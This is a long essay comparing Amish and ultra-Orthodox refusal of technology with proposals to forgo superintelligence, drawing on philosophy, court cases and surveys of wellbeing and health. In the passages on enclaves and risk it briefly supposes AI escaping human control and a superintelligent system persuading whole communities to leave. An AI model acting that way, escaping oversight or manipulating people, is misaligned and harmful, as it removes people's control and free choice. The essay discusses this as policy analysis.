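In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticise judging people's welfare by their preferences. By that measure, the fox loses nothing by not having the grapes, although he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

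The economist Amartya Sen gave a real example, a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent. Widows were notoriously deprived, and Sen took their answers as a sign of how little they had learned to expect. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme made them aware that life could be different.

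The Amish are not much like these women. They see every day how their neighbours live, and they can decline baptism without being shunned. By Elster's test, which suits their case, necessity can't have produced a person's desire to do something if the person is free not to do it. Many Amish teenagers go through *rumspringa*, a period before baptism when some of them buy cars, wear ordinary clothes and go to parties. In *Kevin Kelly on Advice, Travel, and Tech* (2023), Kelly told the economist Tyler Cowen that only a few percent of Amish children leave the church.

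Kelly's conclusion that those who stay know exactly what they are giving up is too strong. Teenagers on rumspringa find out about cars, music and parties, but not about laboratories or universities. With eight years of schooling, they would need years of study before medicine was a real option. They also decide whether to stay knowing that their family and nearly all their friends belong to the community. The political scientist Steven Mazie argued in *Consenting Adults?* (2005) that rumspringa does not give young Amish people an adequate choice.

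Baptism therefore answers Elster's objection better for some technologies than for others. A man who drove a car at 18 and then gave it up has an informed preference about cars. If he says he never wanted to be a scientist, that is weaker evidence of an informed preference, because he left school at 14 and has little idea what the work is like.

No one could pass Elster's test for superintelligence, because nobody has lived with it and everyone has grown up expecting to die within about a century. People who say they would be content without it may, like the fox, be dismissing what they cannot have. But people who live with a lot of technology have adapted to their circumstances too, and Kelly admits that people find it harder to feel fulfilled as their options multiply. Elster also described the opposite of sour grapes, wanting something because it is out of reach, and some of the people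 who long to live for 1,400 years may be doing that.

So the idea of adaptive preferences weakens the evidence from contentment, but it doesn't show that contented people have lost anything. To show that, a critic needs some other standard of a good life. Nussbaum's list of capabilities that everyone should have, whether or not they choose to use them, includes good health and an adequate education. An education that stops at eighth grade may not meet her standard. People could still meet it without superintelligence, because the length of life on her list is only "a human life of normal length."

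### Children and schooling

Amish adults have at least made a choice, but their children grow up under choices others made. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court had to decide how far parents may go in making such choices. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after eighth grade, and a court fined each father five dollars.

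The Supreme Court sided with the parents. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that compulsory high school threatened the survival of Amish communities, and that the Amish already trained their teenagers well for Amish life. Wisconsin argued that children who later left would be unprepared for the outside world, but Burger thought this was speculative.

Justice William Douglas dissented in part. Yoder's daughter Frieda had testified that high school was against her own religious beliefs, so Douglas agreed with the decision in her father's case. Nobody had asked the other two children for their views, and he wanted a court to hear them before ruling on their fathers' cases. An Amish child, he wrote, "may want to be a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer," and would have to break with Amish tradition to become one.

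The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this concern in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust. A ten-year-old can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate her right to do so by making the choice impossible before she grows up. Feinberg thought education should leave a child with as many opportunities as possible. Even so, he found *Yoder* a hard case, because two more years of school would open few careers in a complex modern economy.

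Another philosopher, Claudia Mills, replied in 2003 that no upbringing can keep every option open. Parents who give their children a taste of many sports, instruments and religions cannot also bring them up wholly in one tradition. An Amish childhood offers skill with animals and a closeness to neighbours that an outsider can hardly acquire at 25. Her argument works well against Feinberg's demand that children have as many opportunities as possible, but less well against the more modest demand that they have a reasonable range of options, including a practical chance to leave.

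A girl who wants to be an oceanographer and can't become one has lost something by her own account, so the objection about children doesn't impose an outsider's values. But a lack of schooling is what holds her back, and the Amish could in principle keep their buggies and send their children to high school, which is close to what Kelly suggested to Hoffman. *Yoder* therefore shows more about what children lose through a closed upbringing than about what they lose when their community refuses machines.

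### People born after a permanent refusal

A young Amish woman who wants a different life can find one in the next town, because the people there never agreed to live by the Ordnung. A permanent, worldwide relinquishment of superintelligence would leave no such place to go, so someone with an incurable disease could not move to a country that had built superintelligence and found a cure. Burger defended the Amish way of life partly because it "interferes with no rights or interests of others," which nobody could say of a permanent ban covering all of humanity.

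Feinberg's idea therefore counts against both a permanent ban and building superintelligence. A generation that built it would also be choosing for everyone born later, who might be unable to return to a world without it. If it killed everyone, it would end every child's future. Someone acting as a trustee for later generations would refuse for now and leave them able to reconsider.

It's unclear when the trust would end, however, because humanity doesn't come of age after a known number of years, as a child does. Bostrom describes how a temporary pause might last indefinitely even if nobody intended it to. The people in charge might always be neither very old nor very sick, and so have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. By then, other people in the same position would have replaced them, and they would have their own reasons to wait.

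Complaints from people in the distant future also run into what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A permanent ban would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations probably everyone alive would owe their existence to it. A person born 300 years later could hardly say the ban had made her worse off, since without it she would never have been born. But the problem doesn't apply to people already alive when the ban begins, such as a ten-year-old, who would exist with or without the ban and would have had no say in it.

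## The view that each community should choose for itself

Some writers think the most important people in the Amish example are the neighbours who never adopted the Ordnung. The Amish refuse cars while their neighbours drive, so on this view humanity may never have to make one collective decision about a technology.

### Bailey and the right to say no

In *Enough*, McKibben called the technologies he opposed "anti-choice" because an engineered child has no say in which genes his parents pick. He thought society should decide through politics where to stop. In his review for Reason, Ronald Bailey called this exactly backward. McKibben had offered China, Japan and the Amish as societies that gave something up. Bailey replied that rulers in China and Japan had decided for their subjects, and that only the Amish had chosen for themselves, while leaving everyone else alone. He wrote that McKibben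 could do the same by declining to engineer his own children.

Bailey says that decisions about birth, disease and death are "personal questions" which voters have no business settling, and that each person must choose for himself. The Amish example does not support this, because the Ordnung binds every baptized member. Bailey could answer that members agreed to be bound when they joined. That is a reasonable defence of the church's authority over adults, but it makes the Amish an example of people handing their choices to a group, not of each person choosing for himself.

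Bailey's argument works best for technologies that affect mainly the people who use them. He says that people who found a very long life empty could give it up, so if immortality is a problem, it is "a self-correcting problem." Genetic enhancement is a harder case because enhanced children would compete with the others. Bailey replies that political equality depends on people's ability to tell right from wrong, which better genes for health or memory would not change, and that cheap enhancement would give every child advantages that some now get by luck. This answers the worry about votes and legal rights, but it does little to help a family that refuses enhancement and whose children then lose jobs to their enhanced classmates.

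### Boyd and communities with shared ends

In a 2024 essay for The New Atlantis, Brian Boyd argues that each community should choose which technologies to accept. He calls such choices "Amistics", a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*. In the novel, debris from the Moon destroys life on the Earth's surface, and five thousand years later the descendants of a few women who survived in orbit have formed cultures that accept different technologies. According to the novel, every culture has always made these choices, usually without noticing. Boyd thinks the Amish are distinctive because they know they are choosing.

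He favours communities because people can't decide which tools they need until they agree on what they want to become, and a congregation can agree on that but a country of 300 million probably can't. Communities also make refusals easier to keep. A parent who refuses to buy a child a smartphone has an easier time when the parents of the child's friends have refused too.

Boyd accuses AI companies of skipping this step by writing ethical principles for all of humanity. The most careful attempt he knows of is a 2024 experiment by the Meaning Alignment Institute, partly funded by OpenAI. A chatbot asked 500 people how ChatGPT should answer contentious questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It kept asking each person why until it reached a value that the person recognised as their own. Participants then voted on which of two values was wiser in a particular situation.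 About 89% agreed that the process had stated their preferred value fairly, including people whose value did not win.

Boyd admires the experiment but thinks that whoever designs such a system still decides which options people get to consider. In one test, a parent told the resulting chatbot that his son hated taking Ritalin and was bored at school. It suggested talking to the doctor and asked what a good day at school would look like for the boy. Boyd might have told a fellow father to take his son out of the school, and he doubts that OpenAI would let ChatGPT say so. He would prefer several AI systems, each trained in the wisdom of one tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism. A chatbot would ask which tradition a person belonged to before answering some moral questions. He suggests that the Vatican, Israel and Bhutan could each run such a project. So Boyd wants communities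 to build their own AI as well as refuse some of what others build.

He also faults Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that everyone would die if AI development went ahead, and concluded, "Shut it down." Boyd objects that Yudkowsky, like the companies he opposes, speaks for the whole human race. He says that nobody has the legal power to shut AI down, and that putting the problem that way keeps his own community from thinking about what it wants from AI and what it can do about it.

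This is a fair point about where a parent or pastor should spend effort, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's prediction. If he is right, what Boyd's community wants from AI will not matter for long, and the fact that no one has the power to stop development is a reason to create that power. Boyd accepts this reasoning for weapons. He writes that "we should entirely ban lethal autonomous weapons systems," and since readers can't achieve that alone, he asks them to press their representatives for partial measures, such as letting AI target tanks and planes but never people. He cites the international limits on chemical weapons as a precedent. He presumably makes an exception for weapons because a congregation can't protect itself from them by declining to own them. Yudkowsky says the same of superintelligence. The two men therefore disagree less about who should decide than about how dangerous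 the technology is, and Boyd doesn't estimate the danger.

### Borrowing the method

Mathias Risse and Ethan Zuckerman both take a way of deliberating from the Amish, and neither treats it as a case for or against a ban. Risse holds that technology is never neutral. He takes three senses in which it is political from Marxist writers, who have long studied how technology shapes history, and argues that followers of the liberal philosopher John Rawls should accept versions of them too. If technology affects who holds power as much as a constitution does, it belongs at the centre of politics. But he is talking about mainstream politics, which makes laws for people who disagree about what life is for, and an Amish district has far fewer such disagreements to settle.

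Zuckerman wants scholars to evaluate tools before adopting them, as the Amish do. He uploaded one of his laboratory's papers and some press coverage to Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions from documents the user supplies. It produced a good summary, with footnotes, and a ten-minute podcast. When he asked whether snakes are amphibians, it replied that its documents were about social media. The tool worried him more than ChatGPT's mistakes had, because he could imagine relying on it. He feared that students who let it summarise the literature might never learn to do so themselves, and that he might lose the skill too.

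Scholars form a looser community than an Amish district. They share some aims, and a department could forbid such tools in a doctoral thesis. But they make no vow to one another, and a university that banned the tools would still compete for grants with universities that allowed them. Zuckerman himself describes AI as seemingly unavoidable. A profession can set rules for training and examinations fairly easily because it controls who qualifies, but it has much less control over how its qualified members work.

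### Gates's forecast

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said that "a lot of humanity may choose not to live at the technological frontier," as Amanda Harding reported for The Daily Wire, and pointed to the Amish as a small group that already lives this way. He was speaking on The Verge's *Decoder* podcast, in an interview that EconoTimes' *Gates Says AI Transition to Abundance Could Take About 20 Years* (2026) dates to October 22. His reason was that people get something from helping each other and from coming up with unique ideas. According to TMZ's *Bill Gates Predicts Some People Will Reject A.I. for Amish Lifestyle* (2026), he imagined people using AI for some things but leaving childcare, cooking, art and sports to humans, even where machines could do them better.

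The Amish are weak evidence for so large a movement. They make up about one in a thousand people in the United States and Canada, and almost all of them grew up in Amish families. Gates also describes something much milder than the Ordnung. A family could let robots grow its food and build its house but still cook its own dinner, without needing a bishop or members' meeting. Many people might well live like that, but they would keep the activities they enjoy and leave the rest to machines, whereas the Amish give up conveniences they would like to have.

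Gates does not think such choices remove the need for general rules. In the same interview he called for government regulation and said that other regulated industries "are not a millionth as dangerous as AI." He had already proposed, in an essay in August 2026, that society reserve some work for people. The Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Calls For 'Human Reserved' Jobs* reports that he compared this to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to because too much would be lost. His example was the "irreplaceably human" care his father received before dying of Alzheimer's disease.

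A nature reserve protects land because nobody may build there. To work in the same way, reserved work would need a law that binds hospitals and patients who would prefer a robot. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) describes the proposal as governments deliberately stopping machines from replacing people. According to the Russian outlet RTVI, Gates would even support a worldwide agreement to slow AI down, although he doesn't expect one. So he agrees with Bailey that people can live differently side by side, but he wants much more from government.

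### Nozick's framework

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, worked out the theory behind this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), decades before anyone applied it to AI. Most of the book defends a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. In the last part, Nozick asks whether such a state could inspire anyone. He observes that people differ so much that no single kind of community could be best for all of them. He proposes a framework in which people may form any community they like, leave when they wish and persuade others to join, but may not force their ideal on anyone.

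The framework doesn't require the communities themselves to be free. Members may agree to restrictions that Nozick would never let a state impose, so a village could forbid private property or cars. This fills the gap in Bailey's argument, because an individual's right to choose includes the right to join a community that will then make many choices for them. The Amish fit the framework well, since membership begins with an adult vow and unhappy members can leave.

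Nozick also distinguished three kinds of utopian. Imperialistic utopians want one ideal for everyone and are willing to use force, missionary utopians want it for everyone but will only persuade, and existential utopians want it to exist somewhere for those who choose it. The Amish are existential utopians. McKibben looks like a missionary when he praises restraint, but he becomes an imperialist in Nozick's sense when he asks the law to enforce it. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would object to being called imperialists, because most of them want to stop their neighbours from endangering them, not to impose a way of life. Nozick's minimal state exists partly to provide that protection.

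He knew that real communities fall short of his model. He noted that they affect one another, so they need some way to defend themselves and settle disputes. He also noted that it takes effort to find out what life is like elsewhere, and that some communities will try to keep their members from finding out. He worried particularly about children, who need to learn what alternatives exist even if their parents would prefer that they didn't. An Amish school that stops at eighth grade raises this problem.

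### What an enclave would need

If superintelligence existed and had killed no one, a few million people who wanted to live without it would need more than permission to do so.

They would need land and some way to pay for it. Amish families buy farms at market prices, pay property tax and settle hospital bills in cash, and they earn the money largely by selling milk, furniture and building work to outsiders. Gates told *Decoder* that unless people choose to slow AI down massively or stop it, robots will build houses, grow food and perform surgery, and most goods will not require human labour. A district could still feed itself, but it might have little to sell. Some customers would keep paying extra for a table made by a person, though perhaps too few to support millions of people. Land might also become more expensive, since it is one of the few things machines cannot make.

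Governments could share out the gains from AI, and Gates has proposed taxing AI and robots for that purpose. For the Amish, accepting the money would be a serious compromise. Many see accepting public insurance as a failure to rely on God and the church, and they fought for years to stay out of Social Security, the American system of state pensions. In 1961 the tax authorities seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who refused to pay the contributions. An enclave that lived on monthly payments from the owners of superintelligence would also depend on the outside world far more than one that earns its living by selling cheese to outsiders.

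An enclave would also need exemptions from laws written for everyone else. Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security in 1965, provided they gave up the benefits and their church looked after its own members. The courts have been less reliable. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an Amish carpenter who employed other Amish had to pay the tax on their wages despite his religious objection. Chief Justice Burger, who had sided with the Amish parents in *Yoder* ten years earlier, wrote that people who go into business by choice can't impose their own religious limits on a tax system that binds everyone. Congress extended the exemption to such employers in 1988.

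An enclave might find exemptions harder to get in a world with superintelligence than the Amish did. A government might require an AI system to check every diagnosis, or ban human drivers, and therefore buggies, from public roads. Once machines prevented nearly all deaths from childhood disease and traffic accidents, a district that still had such deaths would look negligent to its neighbours. When the Amish won their exemptions, their lives differed much less from other people's.

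Members would need a practical way to leave. A legal right to leave may be worth little to someone who would lose everything by using it. Hutterites, who like the Amish descend from the Anabaptists, hold property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused a share of a colony's assets to men whom the colony had expelled for joining another church. Amish families own their own farms and tools, so a person who leaves can keep what is his, but he still has to make a living with an eighth-grade education. Superintelligence might make leaving easier. A lack of schooling would matter less if nobody outside needed a job, and a machine tutor could teach a 25-year-old what he missed. But a system more persuasive than any bishop might also persuade a whole Amish district to leave within a few years, if its owners allowed it to try.

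The remaining condition is the one an enclave would control least. Somebody outside would be strong enough to take its land or talk its members into leaving, and would have to decide not to. The Amish already depend on such restraint, since the United States could have forced them into high schools and did not. The few inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who use bows and arrows and attack most people who land, depend on it even more. They remain undisturbed largely because India, which governs the island, forbids anyone to go near it. Many other small peoples had no government willing to stop neighbours who wanted their land.

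In a world with superintelligence, the system itself or the people who control it would have to show that restraint for as long as the enclave existed, and the enclave could not enforce a promise from either. Each community's freedom to choose therefore depends on at least one rule that everyone keeps, including the most powerful, and somebody has to establish that rule before superintelligence exists.

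### Bearing the risk of what others build

Everything in that list assumes that superintelligence is safe enough for enclaves to exist. If it isn't, refusing it won't protect a community. Gates, whose forecast is the most hopeful about enclaves, told Scott Detrow (2026), in *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word*, that his concerns included the possibility of AI "out of human control in a way that's detrimental to all of humanity." Boyd concedes something similar when he writes that AI will be interested in you even if you are not interested in AI.

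As an invented example, suppose an Amish district values its future without superintelligence at 95 out of 100 and extinction at 0, and that the companies building superintelligence have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The expected value of the district's future is then 90% of 95, or 85.5. No rule in its Ordnung can prevent that 9.5-point loss, because the 10% risk depends entirely on what the companies do.

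Defenders of community choice can reply that the district doesn't have to accept the 10% danger. It can press the government for safety rules while living as it likes. If the rules cut the danger to 2%, the district's expected value rises to 93.1. A ban that worked perfectly would add only 1.9 points, and its supporters would have to weigh that gain against the surveillance needed to enforce it and the sick people who would go without a cure. Boyd takes this regulatory approach to autonomous weapons, and Gates wants something close to it for AI in general.

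The reply is sound if rules can reduce the danger that far. Yudkowsky's central claim is that they can't, because he thinks a single builder anywhere is enough to cause the disaster. If rules could only cut the district's danger from 10% to 9%, a ban would cut it by nearly nine points more. People who favour community choice therefore have to estimate the danger. Bailey never had to do this, because no one expected a genetically enhanced child to kill all the neighbours.

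Communities that refuse technologies also have little practice at pressing for rules that bind other people. The Amish formed a national steering committee in 1966 to negotiate with Washington about the military draft. It has since taken up other disputes with the government, but it seeks room for the Amish to live by their own rules and has not asked anyone else to give up cars. Haredi parties in Israel have been bolder. In 1982 Agudat Yisrael got the government to stop the national airline, El Al, from flying on the Sabbath. It could do this because the prime minister needed its votes to stay in office and the state owned the airline. A few Amish districts would have no such power over an AI company, so they would need allies in the society they keep apart from.

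Nozick's own theory could justify a ban, not just rules. Earlier in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he discusses people whose actions might harm others, such as a man with epilepsy who wants to drive. He allows others to forbid the man from driving if the risk is great enough, but they must compensate him for the disadvantage, because they are restricting him for their own safety. Building superintelligence would seem risky enough to forbid if it has anything like a 10% chance of killing everyone. A libertarian who thinks that every community should live as it pleases could then consistently support a worldwide ban.

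He would still owe compensation to the people whom the ban left worse off. Others can pay for taxis for the man who may not drive. It is much harder to compensate a woman dying of a disease that superintelligence might have cured. An Amish district that had campaigned for the ban would be among those who owed her compensation.

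## What the communities themselves say they lose

People who say that the Amish lose nothing by refusing cars or computers may mean that members feel no loss, that they feel a loss but think it worth bearing, or that they give up nothing of value, whatever they feel. One of these can be true when another is false. A Haredi mother who spends a day on errands that her neighbour does online may hate the waste and still think her community worth it. An Amish woman who has never heard of a screening test doesn't feel its absence, but she has lost something if it would have found her cancer in time.

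The argument from refusal assumes that members lose little or nothing by their own values. A member who says refusal is worthwhile may still have lost a lot.

### How satisfied the Amish say they are

In 2005, Robert Biswas-Diener, Joar Vittersø and Ed Diener published a survey testing whether most people outside industrial societies are happy too. It covered 358 people in three groups that live with few possessions: the Amish, the Maasai of Kenya and the Inughuit of northern Greenland. Maasai interviewers from another region questioned the Maasai aloud, while the Amish filled in written forms in English at home, according to the World Database of Happiness's *Study Biswas-Diener et al. (2005)*. Across all the groups and measures, 84% of participants scored above the neutral point.

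The Amish averaged 4.4 for life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7, only a little above the midpoint, while the Maasai averaged 5.4. In Slate Star Codex's *Are The Amish Unhappy?* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried and failed to reconcile the 4.4 with a figure of 5.8 that Diener and Martin Seligman had given for the Amish of Pennsylvania, which would make them as satisfied as the 400 richest Americans. The paper with the higher figure cites the 2005 study as an unpublished manuscript, but the published version contains no such number. Alexander also doubted Biswas-Diener's later claim that, of students in 31 nations, only Kenyans were less satisfied than the Amish, because the Amish surveyed were 44 years old on average and he could not find the Kenyan figure in the published data on students. He decided to rely on neither number.

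The Amish also rated their lives as a whole lower than any single part of them, while people in rich countries usually do the reverse. They gave their romantic lives 6.1, their health 5.7 and their looks 5.1. Biswas-Diener suspected that this was because the Amish value humility, and someone brought up on Gelassenheit might well find it boastful to give herself a high score. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* found that cultures also differ in how happy people think they ought to be. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) A score of 4.4 for life as a whole could therefore come from a mildly discontented person or from a contented one who distrusts high marks.

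A later survey in Pennsylvania had a sounder design. In *Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* (2019), Miller, Yost and colleagues mailed a questionnaire in 2014 and 2015 to households chosen at random from the directories of three Amish and two conservative Mennonite communities, and 682 adults replied.

| Community | Satisfied or very satisfied with life | Diagnosis of anxiety, depression or bipolar disorder | Likely to see a doctor about a mental problem | Children vaccinated |
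|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster County Amish | 80% | 8% | 58% | 52% |
| Mifflin County Amish | 81% | 10% | 58% | 25% |
| Somerset County Amish | 65% | 6% | 38% | 41% |
| Groffdale Mennonites | 86% | 21% | 80% | 86% |
| Weaverland Mennonites | 94% | 12% | 83% | 95% |
| Pennsylvania adults | 94% | 20% | no figure | 79% |

Miller and colleagues describe these groups as very satisfied with their lives, and four out of five is a high proportion, though lower than the figure for the whole state. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the state's figure is from a 2010 telephone survey and people tend to give more cheerful answers to an interviewer than on paper. In Mifflin County, only 31% of the sample replied.

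The two Mennonite groups make a useful comparison because they separated in 1927 over the car. Weaverland members drive, and Groffdale members still use horses and buggies. Weaverland members were as satisfied as other Pennsylvanians, and all the horse-and-buggy groups were less satisfied. Only about 70 Weaverland members replied, and the groups now differ in more than transport. This is therefore weak evidence that cars make people happier, but it does count against the idea that refusing cars makes people happier.

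### Depression and suicide

The Amish do better on mental health. In the same survey, 10% to 15% of Amish respondents reported at least one recent day of poor mental health, compared with 35% of Pennsylvanians. Respondents also answered questions about their symptoms, and 1% to 5% of the Amish had moderate or severe symptoms of depression, compared with about 9% of American adults in a large 2006 telephone survey that used the same questions. The low number of diagnoses in the table is weak evidence, since many Amish people would not see a doctor about such a problem.

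An earlier study by Kirk Miller and others (2007) compared 288 Amish women in Lancaster County, aged 18 to 45, with about 2,000 other women in central Pennsylvania. The Amish women reported less stress, fewer symptoms of depression, more support from other people and less violence from their partners. They rated their physical health about the same as the other women did. But Miller and colleagues cite a 1990 survey by Fuchs and others that found more depression among the Amish than among other people.

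Suicide rates are a more objective measure, because they don't depend on how people fill in a form. In *Suicide Patterns in a Religious Subculture*, Kraybill, Hostetler and Shaw used state health records on an Amish settlement in Pennsylvania and found a lower rate than in the general population, which they attribute to the moral order of the religious community. But families may have hidden some suicides, and the records end in 1983, when far more Amish men still farmed.

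Heredity also plays a part. Janice Egeland and James Sussex (1985) traced all 26 suicides they could find among the Amish of southeastern Pennsylvania over a hundred years. Twenty-four of the people had had a serious mood disorder, and about three-quarters came from four family lines that made up only 16% of the population. With so few suicides, a few families can raise or lower a whole settlement's rate, whatever its rules about machines.

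One writer's impressions fit the better survey results. Amish America's *An Amish Suicide* says that Amish adults generally seem satisfied with their lot, though the writer sometimes senses discontent. It also mentions mental health centres specifically for the Amish and related groups.

### Staying and leaving

The Amish also answer by joining or leaving the church. Typically 85% or more of young people join, according to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*, and a few members leave after baptism. Because this decision has large consequences, it should be better evidence of their views than a questionnaire answer.

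Stricter Amish groups keep more of their children. In Ohio in 2005, the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97%, the Old Order 86% and the more lenient New Order 60%, according to Quaker Theology's *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*. If people left because they missed technology, one would expect the stricter groups to lose more. A defender of refusal could reasonably take this as a sign that people who give up more get more in return.

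Donald Kraybill gives a different explanation in MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*. He says that conservative families tend to live in secluded places, and that their restrictions make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. The most progressive families already live much like the related churches that permit cars, so leaving is a smaller change for their children, and about half of them leave. If he is right, a retention rate of 97% partly reflects how hard it is to leave. It also doesn't show how many of those who stayed would have preferred the same church with a few more machines.

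Members may not know how many people leave. Kevin Kelly writes in The Technium that Leon Hoffman, the Amish student who stayed with him, said only two or three of about 300 friends his age had left the church. Those who left still led lives that were restricted by ordinary American standards. Hoffman's circle may have been unusually loyal, or he may not have counted people he had lost touch with.

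Researchers found only 154 people who had joined the Amish from outside in nearly a century, according to Amish America's *Study*. But besides giving up some technologies, converts must accept the faith and learn Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect that the Amish speak at home. These requirements may deter people who would happily give up their cars, so the small number of converts is weak evidence of how people feel about the limits on technology.

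### What women say about the internet

Happiness surveys don't measure what people miss, but the Israeli media scholar Rivka Neriya-Ben Shahar asked members of these communities about it. She grew up in an ultra-Orthodox settlement in Gaza, according to Anabaptist World's *In strict sects, media pose a puzzle*. *Old Order Amish and Jewish ultra-Orthodox women's responses to the internet* (2018) describes her eight stays on an Amish family's farm in Lancaster County between 2012 and 2017.

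*Negotiating agency* (2017) draws on questionnaires from 40 Amish women in Lancaster County and 42 ultra-Orthodox women in Israel. Assistants from each community found the participants through people they knew, so the sample isn't random. Only 8 of the Amish women had ever used the internet, compared with 21 of the ultra-Orthodox. All but three of the 82 women said browsing the internet did not fit their community's values, and some from both groups called it a tool of Satan.

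She also asked which device they would choose if their community allowed one of three: television, radio or the internet. Sixteen of the Amish women and 18 of the ultra-Orthodox women would choose none. One Amish woman wrote that none of them tempted her at all. Neriya-Ben Shahar emphasises this large minority, because these women would refuse a device even if their community allowed it. The other 24 women in each group picked one. The question invited them to choose, and they may not have wanted their church or rabbi to change the rule. Even so, a majority named something forbidden or restricted that they would have some use for.

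Her conclusion that the women who never go online are "well aware of what they are missing" goes too far, because 32 of the Amish women had never used the internet and could know its benefits only from what others told them.

One ultra-Orthodox woman, who used a heavily filtered connection at work, wrote that she was giving up convenience, information she needed and cheaper goods. Rachel, a 26-year-old Amish woman, told Neriya-Ben Shahar that the more simply you live, "the easier to stay godly within." On this view, doing without is a discipline that people practise for a spiritual benefit.

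The losses are clearest in 25 interviews with ultra-Orthodox women in Israel who did not use the internet, reported in *There are only a few things that you cannot manage without internet* (Neriya-Ben Shahar, Marciano and Schejter, 2023). An ultra-Orthodox assistant conducted the interviews between 2017 and 2019. The women were 27 to 51 years old and had 3 to 15 children. Many were their family's main earners, in one of the poorest communities in the country.

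Blumi, a kindergarten teacher with nine children, had begun to feel cut off from relatives in the United States, who used to phone but now share news in a WhatsApp group. When her niece got engaged, her father-in-law wanted to show her husband a picture of the groom, but her husband refused to look. She had stopped thinking about promotion because training other teachers would require a computer. She once spent her whole day off on errands and bought nothing because the prices were too high, then heard that a friend had spent the morning at a filtered computer in Blumi's building. Freida, another teacher, said that "everything has a price" and that she had lost hours because she didn't have email at home.

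Some losses were more serious than a wasted day. Ester, who has arthritis, had to ask somebody to look up side effects that the information with her medicine didn't mention. Lea, a teacher, heard about a newly married woman who walked away from a job because the employer would not turn off the unfiltered internet for her. Blumi's husband was ready to give up his American citizenship, and the pension that went with it, to avoid using the embassy's website. A Hasid eventually filled in the forms for him.

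The women also described gains. A hospital doctor gave Rivki, a shopkeeper, her private number and answered it at four in the morning. Mothers and daughters talked on the phone several times a day. Neriya-Ben Shahar and colleagues argue that asking for help strengthens ties inside and outside the community, and that the women choose belonging to the group over the convenience of being online. They write that these women would lose far more by leaving the community than by living without the internet.

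That last point limits what the interviews can prove. The women were comparing life inside the community, without the internet, with life outside it, away from their families. A woman can sensibly prefer the first and still wish her rabbis would allow email.

In *A forum of their own*, Lev-On and Neriya Ben Shahar studied ultra-Orthodox women in closed forums where they can talk anonymously about things they could not easily raise in their community. The women found the internet empowering but also saw it as a challenge to their way of life. The Nation reports that on an open forum for Orthodox women, some users said AI had got them to see a doctor or dentist. Women who stay offline may lack such help without knowing that it exists.

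### Sacrifice as a sign of commitment

The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1992 that strict religious groups ask their members to give things up because this keeps out people who want the benefits of a generous community without contributing to it. Someone who won't give up the internet probably won't sit up all night with a sick neighbour either. In 2000, Eli Berman applied the idea to ultra-Orthodox Jews, arguing that they accept poverty and strict prohibitions because these give access to a network of charity and mutual help that outsiders can't use.

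If the theory is right, refusing a technology has to be hard. A rule against something nobody wanted would be easy for everyone to obey, so it would not separate the committed members from the rest. Neriya-Ben Shahar makes a similar point about status when she writes that these women's "coins are what they do not have and do not use." A woman who telephones three friends for a recipe she could find online in seconds shows everyone how devout she is, but only because they all know that searching online would be easier.

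A supporter of refusal can accept all this and say that the sacrifice is worth making, but not that there is no sacrifice. Not all Amish rules work this way, though. The ban on owning cars also keeps people near their neighbours, and would do so even if nobody wanted a car.

### Illness and missed care

Medical losses are easier to judge by the communities' own values, because the Amish go to hospital and most say they would use genetic tests. In the three Amish communities that Miller and colleagues surveyed, between 71% and 95% of people would want their spouse tested if they learned that they themselves carried a genetic disease. About a quarter of all respondents agreed that someone who is meant to get a serious disease will get it whatever doctors say, but most of them still wanted the test.

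Inherited disease is common because a few families founded these groups and members marry one another. Researchers have identified more than 100 disease-causing mutations in Amish and related communities. One of them, found in Mifflin County, causes sudden death in infancy. Erik Puffenberger and colleagues (2004) counted 21 affected babies in nine sets of siblings. Refusing technology didn't cause these diseases, and a district with cars and computers would have them too if its members still married within the group.

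Refusing care can make inherited disorders worse. Mifflin County, Pennsylvania, has many cases of propionic acidaemia, which can cause seizures and severe heart problems. A routine blood test can detect it soon after birth, but only 28% of Amish parents in the county said their baby had received a newborn screening test. Only 40% of respondents in the county had a regular doctor, compared with 87% of Pennsylvanians, and hardly any women in any of the Amish communities had recently had a mammogram. Across the whole survey, 30% of people who had needed medical care in the past year gave expense as a reason for delay.

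Vaccination rates are low as well, though the two sets of figures in the table measure slightly different things. The state counts small children who have had all their recommended vaccines, while Miller and colleagues asked parents whether their children had been vaccinated. In 2014, Amish men who had done relief work in the Philippines brought measles back to Ohio, and 383 people caught it, nearly all of them Amish. More than 10,000 people then accepted the vaccine. Amish churches generally don't forbid vaccines, and most parents in Holmes County who refused them told researchers in 2011 that they feared side effects. So the harm from low vaccination comes more from how the Amish live and whom they trust than from anything in the Ordnung.

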